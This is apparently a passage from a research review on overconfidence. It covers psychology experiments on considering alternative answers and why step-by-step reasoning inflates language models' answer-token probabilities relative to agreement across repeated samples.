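The researchers also varied how plausible the wrong option was, using the results of 4,024 high-school seniors who had taken an earlier version of the quiz. On the car-insurance question, 35.0% of the seniors had picked "liability" and 10.5% "comprehensive", so the researchers used "liability" as the plausible wrong option and "comprehensive" as the less plausible one. Each student saw 15 questions with a plausible wrong option and 15 with a less plausible one.

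The reported test statistics imply that separate ratings reduced overconfidence by roughly 7 percentage points. Almost all of the drop came from lower confidence, since accuracy did not change significantly.

A general hint to be less sure could produce a drop like that, so the effect of the wrong options is more informative. Students got more questions right when the wrong option was implausible, so if they judged their answers well, their confidence would have risen too. The next table shows how much accuracy and confidence rose, in standard deviations, among students who chose an answer first. It includes the second experiment, in which one group also explained each option before rating it.

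| Experiment | How students gave their confidence | Rise in accuracy | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single rating | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| First | Separate ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Second | Single rating | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Second | Separate ratings | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Second | Separate ratings after explanations | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With a single rating, confidence hardly changed with the strength of the rival answer, much as it had hardly changed with the strength of contradicting reasons in 1980. With separate ratings in the first experiment, confidence changed about as much as accuracy did. Option fixation predicts this pattern. The second experiment gives weaker support. The groups came in the predicted order, but the differences in how strongly they responded to the wrong options were not statistically significant, and the researchers could not explain why the effects were smaller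 than before.

It is also unclear whether any of the students became better judges. The researchers combined the ratings after the experiment, and a student who gave 80% to "collision" and 40% to "liability" might still have said 80% if asked how sure she was of her answer. The method may therefore be more useful to someone collecting judgements than to the person making them.

### Why shared mistakes feel certain

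In Koriat's later account, people need not favour one answer while they think. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) suggests that each question has a pool of considerations, including facts, associations and hunches, and that people with similar experience share most of this pool. A person draws a small sample from the pool, gives each consideration equal weight, and chooses the answer that more of them support. Confidence depends on how much the sampled considerations agree. This resembles the agreement among a language model's sampled answers, except that the person samples considerations within a single decision.

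Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour Rome and that each person draws seven, a number that Koriat assumed only tentatively. The chance that Rome wins is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{7-k}\approx 0.87$$

Six or seven votes go to Rome in 32.9% of samples, and to India in only 0.4%. So people who choose India usually do so after a close vote and should be less confident. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the Sabines had been Indian and the same 70% of considerations had pointed to Rome, most people would have been wrong and would have felt just as sure.

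Koriat tested this with 41 people and 105 general-knowledge questions, deliberately including many that mislead people. Confidence averaged 70.9% for answers that most people chose and 64.6% for less popular answers. On questions that most people got right, people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person averaged 0.47. On questions that most people got wrong, the correlation was −0.24, so people were more confident when they were wrong. Confidence can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones well on an ordinary quiz just because popular answers are usually right.

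The model could also explain overconfidence. It holds that people's confidence reflects how reliably they would reach the same answer, but researchers compare that confidence with how often the answer is correct. On 36 of the questions, average confidence was 12.4 percentage points above accuracy but only 6.8 points above the share of other people who gave the same answer. When people met the questions a second time, they repeated their answers 12.8 points more often than their confidence would have suggested. These figures are a poor guide to how overconfident people are in general, since so many of the questions were misleading, but they do suggest that confidence is closer to a forecast of agreement than of correctness.

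Explaining an answer could raise confidence in this model by adding considerations that all favour the same side. The considerations would then agree more, but only because the person had stopped sampling evenly. Koriat's basic model assumes random draws, however, so it needs something like option fixation to account for this effect.

### Could tricky questions and random error explain it all?

Some psychologists doubt that overconfidence shows any bias in how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), whom Sieck and colleagues quote, wrote that for general-knowledge questions the idea of such a bias was "approaching the status of a dogma". They concluded that item selection and random error are together enough to explain the observed overconfidence.

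Item selection means researchers choose too many tricky questions. In most countries the largest city is the capital, so a person who relies on this rule can reasonably be quite confident. A quiz full of exceptions, such as Australia and Turkey, would make the same person look badly overconfident. Koriat cites several studies in which representative questions reduced or eliminated overconfidence, and others in which it persisted.

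Random error can produce overconfidence even if a person's inner sense of certainty is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the quiz-taker is guessing on 20 questions and knows it. She should write 0.5 for each, but she sometimes misreads her own feeling. Because the scale starts at 0.5, she can only err upwards. If she writes 0.6 for half of the questions, her average confidence is 0.55 but her expected accuracy is 0.50, even though she weighed the evidence without bias.

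The experiments with separate ratings are good evidence that tricky questions do not fully explain overconfidence. All the students answered the same 30 questions, with wrong options drawn in the same way, so trickiness cannot explain why one rating method produced less overconfidence than another.

Random error is harder to rule out. Separate ratings let students who had already chosen an answer give it less than 50%, but they also lowered confidence among students who did not choose first. The researchers treated whichever option these students rated higher as their choice, so their confidence could not fall below 50% with either method. This suggests that separate ratings did more than remove the lower limit of the scale. Random error could still play a part, because two ratings together may contain less noise than one. Less noise would reduce overconfidence and might also make confidence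 respond more to the wrong options. Sieck and colleagues object that error models can accommodate almost any result afterwards and did not predict this one. That criticism is fair, but a model can fail to predict a result and still be partly right. Neglect of the other option seems likely to contribute to overconfidence, but these experiments don't establish how much it contributes on an ordinary quiz.

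### Why one supporting reason changed nothing

Writing a supporting reason probably left confidence unchanged in 1980 because people had already thought of the reason, as Koriat's group suggested. Most of Anderson's students had presumably never wondered whether risk-takers make good firefighters, so asking them to explain the relationship gave many of them a new argument. The quiz-taker, however, chose Rome herself. If the Assess-Search-Construct model is right, she had constructed an explanation for Rome before she chose it, so her confidence already reflected that explanation. The ordinary questions in the 1980 experiment would then be a poor baseline, because people were explaining their answers to themselves there too.

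The firefighter experiment offers some indirect support for this. Students who wrote nothing still had a gap of 36 points after learning that the cases were invented, possibly because some of them had explained the relationship to themselves. But this is an inference, since the 1980 experiment compared what people wrote and did not record what they thought beforehand. The tasks also differed in size, as the 1980 volunteers wrote one reason per question, while Anderson's students wrote a whole explanation of a single relationship.

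Giving more reasons for an answer does not always make people surer of it. In *Information-Based and Experience-Based Metacognitive Judgments*, Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008) distinguished between the content of reasons and the effort of finding them. People asked for four reasons supporting an answer were less confident than people asked for only one. A longer list contains more evidence, but someone who struggles to complete it may take the struggle as a sign that her case is weak. The researchers expected confidence to rise with the number of reasons when people volunteer them because they come to mind easily.

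On this reading, explaining an answer should increase confidence most when people would not otherwise have thought of the explanation, for example because someone else picked the answer. It should add little for an answer they already favour. Explaining the answer they rejected should give them a new argument for it and so lower their confidence in the one they chose. This is consistent with the low confidence of the students who explained both options in the finance quiz.

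## When does considering other possibilities lower people's overconfidence, and when does it backfire?

Explaining a rejected answer, as some students did in the finance quiz, is one way to make people consider other possibilities. Psychologists have also asked people to explain a second outcome, list what they don't know, make extra guesses or give every outcome a probability. Some of these methods lower confidence, but others raise it.

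### Explaining a second outcome

People who explain one outcome come to think it more likely, and Hirt and Markman tested whether explaining another outcome afterwards undoes this. In their first experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each man's test answers were half risky and half cautious, so the cases gave no reason to link risk-taking with success. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better then put the correlation between risk-taking and success at 0.65, and those who explained why risk-takers might do worse put it at −0.17. A control group that did maths problems estimated it at 0.32. Students who explained two different relationships gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they had explained.

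The third experiment shows that the second outcome has to be believable. The researchers asked 115 baseball fans to estimate the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993.

| What the fans explained first | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
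| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, and explaining how they might win hardly lowered the estimate. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked the Phillies higher than fans who had explained only an Expos win, although they hadn't written about the Phillies. Hirt and Markman concluded that considering one plausible rival leads people to think of others.

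Even considering a plausible rival only removed the confidence that the first explanation had added. Fans' estimates returned to about 46%, which may still have been too high for one team out of seven. These experiments therefore show how to undo a bias that a researcher has just created, but it may be harder to reduce the overconfidence people already had.

### Listing what you don't know

To explain that ordinary overconfidence, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues proposed in *Known Unknowns* that people neglect missing information as well as contrary evidence. A known unknown is something a person knows she doesn't know, and which would change her confidence if she found it out. In the quiz about the Sabines, a faint memory of the name from a book about India would be contrary evidence, because it favours the other answer. Not knowing whether the artist painted only Roman subjects would be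 a known unknown, because the missing fact could help or hurt the case for Rome.

In theory, noticing such a gap shouldn't change the confidence of someone who has already allowed for it. Suppose the quiz-taker is 80% sure of Rome, and the fact about the artist is equally likely to raise that to 95% or lower it to 65%. Her average confidence after learning the fact would be

$$0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.65=0.80$$

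so 80% is already right. She should lower her figure only if she had been treating the gap as though it weren't there.

The researchers compared the two kinds of request in two experiments. In the first, 254 people in Los Angeles answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons in favour of options they had rejected, another listed two things they didn't know that would help them choose, and a third wrote nothing. In the second experiment, 250 people answered ten two-option questions without any request, then ten more with one of the two requests. The figures before the arrows are for the first ten questions.

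| Experiment and request | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: no request | 37.6% | 61.1% | 23.5 |
| First: reasons for a rival | 44.2% | 61.4% | 17.2 |
| First: missing information | 41.3% | 56.8% | 15.5 |
| Second: reasons for a rival | 63.5% → 62.6% | 68.0% → 66.0% | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| Second: missing information | 62.3% → 62.0% | 67.8% → 62.8% | 5.5 → 0.8 |

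Listing missing information lowered confidence by about 4 to 5 percentage points in both experiments. In the first experiment, giving reasons for a rival answer raised accuracy without changing confidence, perhaps because some people saw that an option they had rejected was better and switched to it. The second experiment did not reproduce this gain in accuracy.

Listing unknowns lowered confidence more than the other method did, but the two methods did not differ significantly in how much they reduced overconfidence in either experiment. Walters and colleagues' description of listing unknowns as the more effective method therefore applies only to its effect on confidence. The second experiment always put the ordinary questions first, but both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice is unlikely to explain the result.

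Asking people to list what they don't know also hints that they should sound less sure, which could explain why their confidence falls. The best evidence against this explanation comes from splitting the second experiment by topic. In four topics where people tended to be overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In five where they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of US states, it only moved from −2.6 to −3.9. A hint should have lowered confidence in both sets of topics. But the difference between the two sets narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063), so the method may be less selective than it looks.

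The method also depends on people knowing enough to recognise what they are missing. Someone who has never heard that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium won't list a country's uranium supply as an unknown.

### Spreading probabilities over every outcome

If people are overconfident because they neglect possibilities, making them consider every possible outcome should help even more. Asking for a belief distribution does this. For example, a person predicting how many points a football team will score sees eight ranges, from "6 points or fewer" to "43 points or more", and divides 100% among them. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) reported that this method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

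Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, found a flaw in that evidence. The earlier researchers asked some people directly for a range they were 90% sure contained the answer, and calculated a 90% range for the others from their belief distributions. The calculated ranges were wider and contained the answer more often, which looks like better calibration. But people given eight boxes may feel they should put some probability in each one. Suppose someone is certain that a team will score between 19 and 30 points, which covers two of the boxes, but puts 2% in each of the other six because she feels she should. That leaves only 88% for 19 to 30, so her calculated 90% range has to be wider, even though she has no doubts.

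Hu and Simmons later found direct signs of this. They asked some people to tick every range that could contain the answer and then fill in a belief distribution. More than 60% of these people gave some probability to ranges they hadn't ticked.

To avoid the problem, the researchers measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered experiments, people predicted sports results or the share of other participants who preferred, say, pizza to pasta. Some also filled in a belief distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence in their prediction from 1 to 9 and gave the probability that it was right or, in most of the studies, close to right. People were overconfident in every group of every study. In the second study, for instance, they gave their predictions a 60.5% chance of being within 5 points of the true score, but only 37.7% were.

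The researchers expected to confirm that belief distributions help. The first study found no significant difference between filling in a belief distribution and stating a 90% range. The other nine studies included a control group that only made predictions. This table shows how much more confident people were after filling in a belief distribution than people in the control group. Statistically significant differences are in bold.

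| Study | Prediction | Confidence rating (1 to 9) | Stated probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | American football scores | **+0.58** | **+4.3** |
| 3, prediction before distribution | Preferences | **+0.34** | **+4.2** |
| 3, prediction after distribution | Preferences | **+0.23** | **+4.6** |
| 4 | Preferences | +0.04 | −1.0 |
| 5 | Preferences | **+0.33** | **+4.0** |
| 6 | American football scores | **+0.54** | +1.7 |
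| 7 | Preferences | +0.25 | +2.8 |
| 8 | Preferences | **+0.26** | +2.3 |
| 9 | Basketball scores | **+0.44** | **+5.2** to **+5.4** in Studies 9 and 10 |
| 10 | Basketball scores | **+0.48** | (as above) |

Stated probability rose by 5.4 points in Study 9 and 5.2 points in Study 10. The effect is small, but only Study 4 shows no sign of it. In Study 3 it appeared even when people filled in the distribution before making a prediction, so they weren't just defending a guess they had already made. Accuracy didn't improve, so people became more overconfident. Filling in belief distributions also didn't make people noticeably better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones.

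The flaw in the older evidence may also affect the confidence figures that Sieck and colleagues calculated from separate ratings in the finance quiz.

### Is it the possibilities or the probabilities?

Hu and Simmons tried other ways of making people consider several outcomes. In Studies 6 and 7, people gave a second-best and a third-best guess, then said how confident they were in their first guess. This raised confidence ratings by about 0.3 in both studies. It also raised stated probability by 4.0 points in Study 7, but hardly at all in Study 6.

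In Study 8, some people only ticked the ranges that might contain the answer. Their confidence ratings were slightly lower than the control group's (b = −0.23, p = 0.047), and their stated probabilities were 1.8 points lower, which was not significant. Because these people had looked at the same ranges as those who filled in a belief distribution, the researchers suspected that confidence rose from allocating probabilities rather than from considering outcomes.

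They tested this in Studies 9 and 10, in which 1,105 and 946 people predicted basketball scores. One group ticked possible ranges, another filled in a belief distribution, and a third did both in that order. The table compares each group's stated probabilities with the control group's, again with significant differences in bold.

| Task | Study 9 (points) | Study 10 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking possible ranges | +2.7 | +1.7 |
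| Allocating probabilities | **+5.4** | **+5.2** |
| Ticking, then allocating | **+5.3** | **+4.7** |

The small drop from ticking did not recur, so it was probably due to chance. As the researchers had predicted, allocating probabilities raised confidence whether or not people had first ticked the possible ranges.

Their explanation is that allocating probabilities reinforces what people already believe. Most people put more than half of the total on the three ranges nearest their own prediction, and may have become surer of it when they saw how little was left for the other ranges. People who put more on those three ranges were also more confident, but this is weak support because people who were already confident would fill in the ranges the same way. Studies 9 and 10 are therefore stronger evidence about which task raises confidence than about why it does. The explanation also doesn't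 easily account for a result from Study 8, in which people who rated how surprising each range would be, without allocating any probability, gave stated probabilities 2.8 points above the control group's. That difference was not significant, but neither was the 2.3-point difference for belief distributions in the same study.

All of these people were online volunteers, and experts might respond differently. The effect also shrank as people made more predictions, and the researchers could not identify why.

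### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Asking for more contrary reasons can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, showed this for hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told some that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, then asked them for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

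In the first experiment, with 56 students, asking for a longer list of thoughts made the other result seem less likely. Students asked for two thoughts gave the losing side a 45% chance of having won, while those asked for ten gave it 24%. Students who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about 55%. If people judged by the content of their thoughts, the longer list should have made the other result seem more likely.

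In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the reported result would have seemed beforehand. Students who knew the result but listed nothing said 58%, compared with 48% for those who didn't know it. Listing two thoughts lowered the figure to 54%, which was not a significant improvement, but being asked for ten raised it to 68%.

The researchers attributed this to ease of retrieval. When people struggle to find reasons, they take the difficulty as a sign that few good ones exist. Students found ten thoughts much harder to produce than two, and those asked for ten managed only about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues found the opposite effect for supporting reasons.

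Two later experiments in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* tested the explanation more directly. People who listed 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias, unless they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, in which case they showed a trend toward less. Apparently, the content of a list can still affect people's judgments when they have another explanation for why it was hard to write. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports a similar backfire when people contracted their brow muscles, as if making an effort, while considering other outcomes.

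Much of this evidence comes from the same research group. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found little hindsight bias among people who had to explain one alternative result for each of four psychology studies. That fits the idea that a short, easy request helps. But everyone in their experiments explained an alternative and nobody had to produce a long list, so the study doesn't test whether asking for many alternatives backfires.

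It is also unclear how far the effect applies to people's confidence in their own answers, since hindsight bias concerns events whose outcome they already know. The effect probably wasn't a serious problem in the 1980 experiment with the table of reasons, because people wrote only about 1.3 reasons against an answer per question.

### Training and teamwork in a forecasting tournament

Laboratory experiments usually last an hour or less. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) followed 2,860 people who made 494,552 forecasts over three years in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 344 questions included who would win an election in Taiwan.

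The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and gave them a practice test with feedback.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
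|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, and the benefit lasted through the year. Untrained team members were more confident than untrained people working alone, but the difference in accuracy was even larger. Their overconfidence was therefore 1.5 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

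The tournament can't show whether writing reasons helped. Moore and colleagues encouraged team members to give reasons for their forecasts, and also to share information, criticise one another's arguments and look for better evidence. No group wrote reasons without the rest of the teamwork, so any of these activities could have produced the gain in accuracy.

The tournament doesn't contradict Hu and Simmons either, although its forecasters were much better calibrated than their participants. Every forecaster had to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, so there was no comparison group that didn't give a belief distribution. The forecasters were also unusually well educated, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts. They received regular Brier scores and knew that they would lose points for exaggerating. Even so, events they gave a 100% chance happened only 84% of the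 time.

### What makes another possibility useful?

The clearest condition is that the other possibility must be plausible. Thinking about a Cubs win made an Expos win seem less certain, but thinking about a Marlins win did not. This may also help to explain why belief distributions fail, because most of the ranges in them are implausible. A person who expects 60% of people to prefer milk chocolate has to consider whether fewer than 10% do, and rejecting that possibility may make her own guess look better. In follow-up studies by Hu and Simmons, people who became more confident often said the task had shown them how unlikely the other outcomes were. Many of those who became less confident said they had noticed possibilities they had missed.

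It also seems to matter whether the task gives people a new reason for doubt. People who list missing information or argue for a believable rival possibility may think of something they had overlooked, but they can divide 100% among the possibilities, or add a second guess close to their first, using only their existing opinion. This is only an inference from separate experiments, and one result fits it poorly. In Hirt and Markman's second experiment, students who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by the same football team ended up no more biased towards that team than students who had explained nothing.

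A request to consider other possibilities should be small enough to satisfy easily. In the experiments on hindsight bias, asking people for two contrary thoughts did no harm, while asking for ten made the bias worse. Someone helping the quiz-taker might therefore ask only for the best argument for India and one fact she would like to look up. If she can't think of either, she may take that as proof that the answer is Rome, although it could just as easily mean that she knows very little about the Sabines.

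## Why does step-by-step reasoning raise a model's probability for wrong answers?

A quiz-taker who writes a page arguing that the Sabines were from Rome can still doubt what she wrote, but a language model's answer-token probability can hardly reflect such doubt. Once the model's reasoning supports Rome, "Rome" is the obvious next word, even if it is the wrong answer.

### Where the uncertainty goes

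Suppose a model answers the question about the Sabines ten times and writes new reasoning each time. The answer is Rome in six runs and India in four, and the model gives its answer a token probability of 0.98 each time. The probability from a single run is therefore just as high when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

For a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, that number is $P(a\mid x,r)$, the chance of writing the answer after this particular reasoning. The model's overall chance of giving the answer is the average over all the reasoning it might have written, weighted by how likely it was to write each version:

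$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

If the remaining 0.02 in each run goes to the other answer, the overall probability of Rome is

$$0.6\times 0.98+0.4\times 0.02=0.596$$

Agreement among the ten runs is 0.6, close to this average, because repeated sampling estimates it. The model could still easily answer either Rome or India, but nearly all of that uncertainty is now about which argument it will write, and the final token's probability doesn't include it. If single runs on such questions are right 60% of the time, the token probability is 38 percentage points too high. It also can't distinguish right runs from wrong ones, because it is 0.98 in all of them.

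When a model answers directly, any uncertainty has to appear in the answer itself, so the probability it assigns to that answer can be quite informative. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that can process images, to judge which of two patches had the higher contrast. They looked at the gap between the scores that the model converts into probabilities for its two possible answers. Among equally difficult images, the model was more likely to be right when the gap was wider. The same was true when it had to recall which of two cities had more people.

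### The same questions with and without reasoning

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to think through at least three steps first. The researchers compared the probabilities of the chosen letters under the two prompts.

Every model gave its chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning. Accuracy also rose, which could justify some of the increase, but the probability of wrong answers rose more than that of right ones. The models generally gave right answers a higher probability to begin with, so those had less room to rise, and the larger increase for wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning favours them. If reasoning lifted every answer to 0.98, one that started at 0.90 would gain 8 percentage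 points and one that started at 0.60 would gain 38, but the probabilities would then be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for each model. The last column covers only the questions on which the model chose the same option with both prompts.

| Model | ECE on all questions, direct → with reasoning | ECE where the answer stayed the same |
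|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for five of the seven models overall, and for all seven on questions where reasoning left the answer unchanged. Accuracy on those questions stayed the same, so the increase must come from the higher probabilities.

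With reasoning, GPT-4o's overall ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11, apparently because reasoning corrected enough answers to make up for the added confidence. Its Brier score also improved, so its token probabilities were slightly more useful with reasoning, as were GPT-4o-mini's. The conclusion that reasoning worsens calibration fits the five small open models better than these two, and all seven are now well behind the best models.

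One example from Fu and colleagues doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation. The question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, and then chose it as the exception. That was the right answer, and its probability was about 10 points higher than without reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicted it. So the token probability measures how predictable the answer is after the preceding text, which usually, but not always, depends on whether the text supports the answer.

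### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Fu and colleagues suspected that a model's own reasoning inflates its probabilities, but they couldn't tell from their comparison which part of the text was responsible. Welch and colleagues investigated this in models that answer questions about images, and they call the effect "implicit answer conditioning". On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose over the course of the reasoning at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

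They then took reasoning that the model Qwen3-VL-8B had already written, replaced every mention of the final answer with a placeholder, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows how well the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones (1 is perfect, 0 is random). The OK-VQA questions are about pictures and require general knowledge.

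| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking ability, while hiding random tokens restored little. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the final answers were the same in the last three rows. Hiding the answer helped much less on MathVista, perhaps because the last steps of a calculation imply the hidden result. Hiding random tokens made ranking worse there, possibly because it removed numbers that the calculation needed.

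Producing more text probably doesn't by itself make a model more confident. In the hidden-answer experiment, the ranking recovered even though the amount of reasoning barely changed. Welch and colleagues also found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence, even after allowing for whether the answer was right, but this is weaker evidence because models tend to write more about hard questions.

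The number of times the reasoning mentioned the answer mattered more. Answers mentioned more often had higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers. In a more extreme test on 200 questions, the researchers asked a model to reason and answer again in the same conversation, where it could see its earlier attempts. After one repetition it was almost certain of its answer, although it had received no new evidence and could copy its previous answer.

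### Do larger text models show the same effect?

The size of the effect seems to depend on how developers trained the model. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 text models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on scientific questions. In two families of reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability ended up on one option. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the probability stayed spread over several options, and calibration was similar to or better than that of the models they were built from.

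According to Müller and colleagues, gpt-oss and Magistral settle on an option early in their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 examine several. That fits the derivation, since reasoning that leaves a question open should leave the next token uncertain. But the researchers only observed this pattern, and the model families differ in many other ways. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, also pushed probabilities towards a single option in many models that don't write long reasoning. A difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one may therefore come from training rather than from the reasoning itself.

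*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off within the same models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. Althoubi then fitted a formula that predicted correctness on a set of mathematics problems from six signals, including agreement, length and answer-token probability.

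In the 8B model, the formula gave token probability a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so a higher probability pointed towards a right answer without reasoning but a wrong one with it. In the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes, but much further below zero with reasoning on (−0.379 against −0.080). A rule for interpreting token probability can therefore fail when the same model starts to reason. These weights apply after the formula has taken the other five signals into account, so they don't show that token probability would point the wrong way if used alone.

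This doesn't necessarily contradict Müller and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 was well calibrated. They used multiple-choice questions, where a model can divide its probability among a few letters, while Althoubi fitted the formula to problems with open-ended answers.

### When is a rise in confidence justified?

A model may be unable to multiply 17 by 24 in one step. If it writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408, its probability for 408 should rise to a high level, because it has done a calculation that it couldn't do without those steps. The same rise would be unjustified if the model had already settled on 408 and then wrote three sentences about why 408 seemed plausible.

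One way to distinguish these cases is to interrupt the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut it off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after the first $i$ sentences, the sentence that matters most is the one with the largest value of

$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1}$$

Most of the rise in confidence came from a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached that sentence after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The reasoning after it often included rechecking and expressions of doubt, but these rarely changed the answer.

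The researchers also changed numbers in the reasoning by up to 5 in either direction to see whether the answer depended on them. They used gpt-oss-20b on problems from a hard mathematics competition. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left that part alone and altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. The answer clearly depended on the early steps. It also depended somewhat on the later ones, since altering half of their numbers changed it in 28% of runs.

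For these results, Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which the model failed without reasoning and reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Reasoning that leads to wrong answers may follow a different pattern.

An answer can depend on every step of the reasoning and still be wrong, since changing a number in a faulty calculation changes its result too. So a fair test also has to compare the rise in confidence with the rise in accuracy.

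### Agreement and its limits

Agreement between runs avoids answer conditioning because each run starts from the question alone. Welch and colleagues compared the ECE of agreement, token probability and the model's own verdict on its answer, using four models on four sets of questions. Without reasoning, token probability was the best calibrated in 13 of the 16 settings. With reasoning, agreement was the best calibrated in 13, and its ECE was lower than without reasoning in all 16.

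Switching from token probability to agreement doesn't always make up for the calibration lost to reasoning. In half of the 16 settings, the best measure with reasoning was worse calibrated than the best one without it. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, token probability had an ECE of 0.047 when the model answered directly, while agreement had an ECE of 0.125 after reasoning. Reasoning didn't make that model's answers more accurate either.

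Checking whether repeated answers agree also takes many tokens. One reasoning model in the study wrote about 1,400 tokens per MathVista question, so ten runs would take about 14,000. Stopping early when the answers match can save some of them. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calculated that such a rule would use 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with no loss of accuracy.

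*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement to be well calibrated in some circumstances. It considers base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Suppose such a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict its training text better if it gave those answers a little less often. Training should remove errors that are this easy to correct, provided the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

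That condition often holds when a model answers directly, but it tends to fail when the model has to work out a solution first. The results of more than 650 tests, with 50 samples per question, mostly fitted this prediction. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems.

But while token probability was too high, agreement was too low on school mathematics problems, where the most common answer was almost always right even when only a modest majority of runs gave it. In the example with ten runs, Rome would have an agreement of 0.6 but a much higher chance of being correct. Models with further training were also underconfident on these problems when they reasoned, but overconfident on harder ones.

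Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement was the only one of four methods that was well calibrated on long, multi-step answers. Their scoring may partly explain why their result differs. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, which can be high even if confidence is consistently too low.

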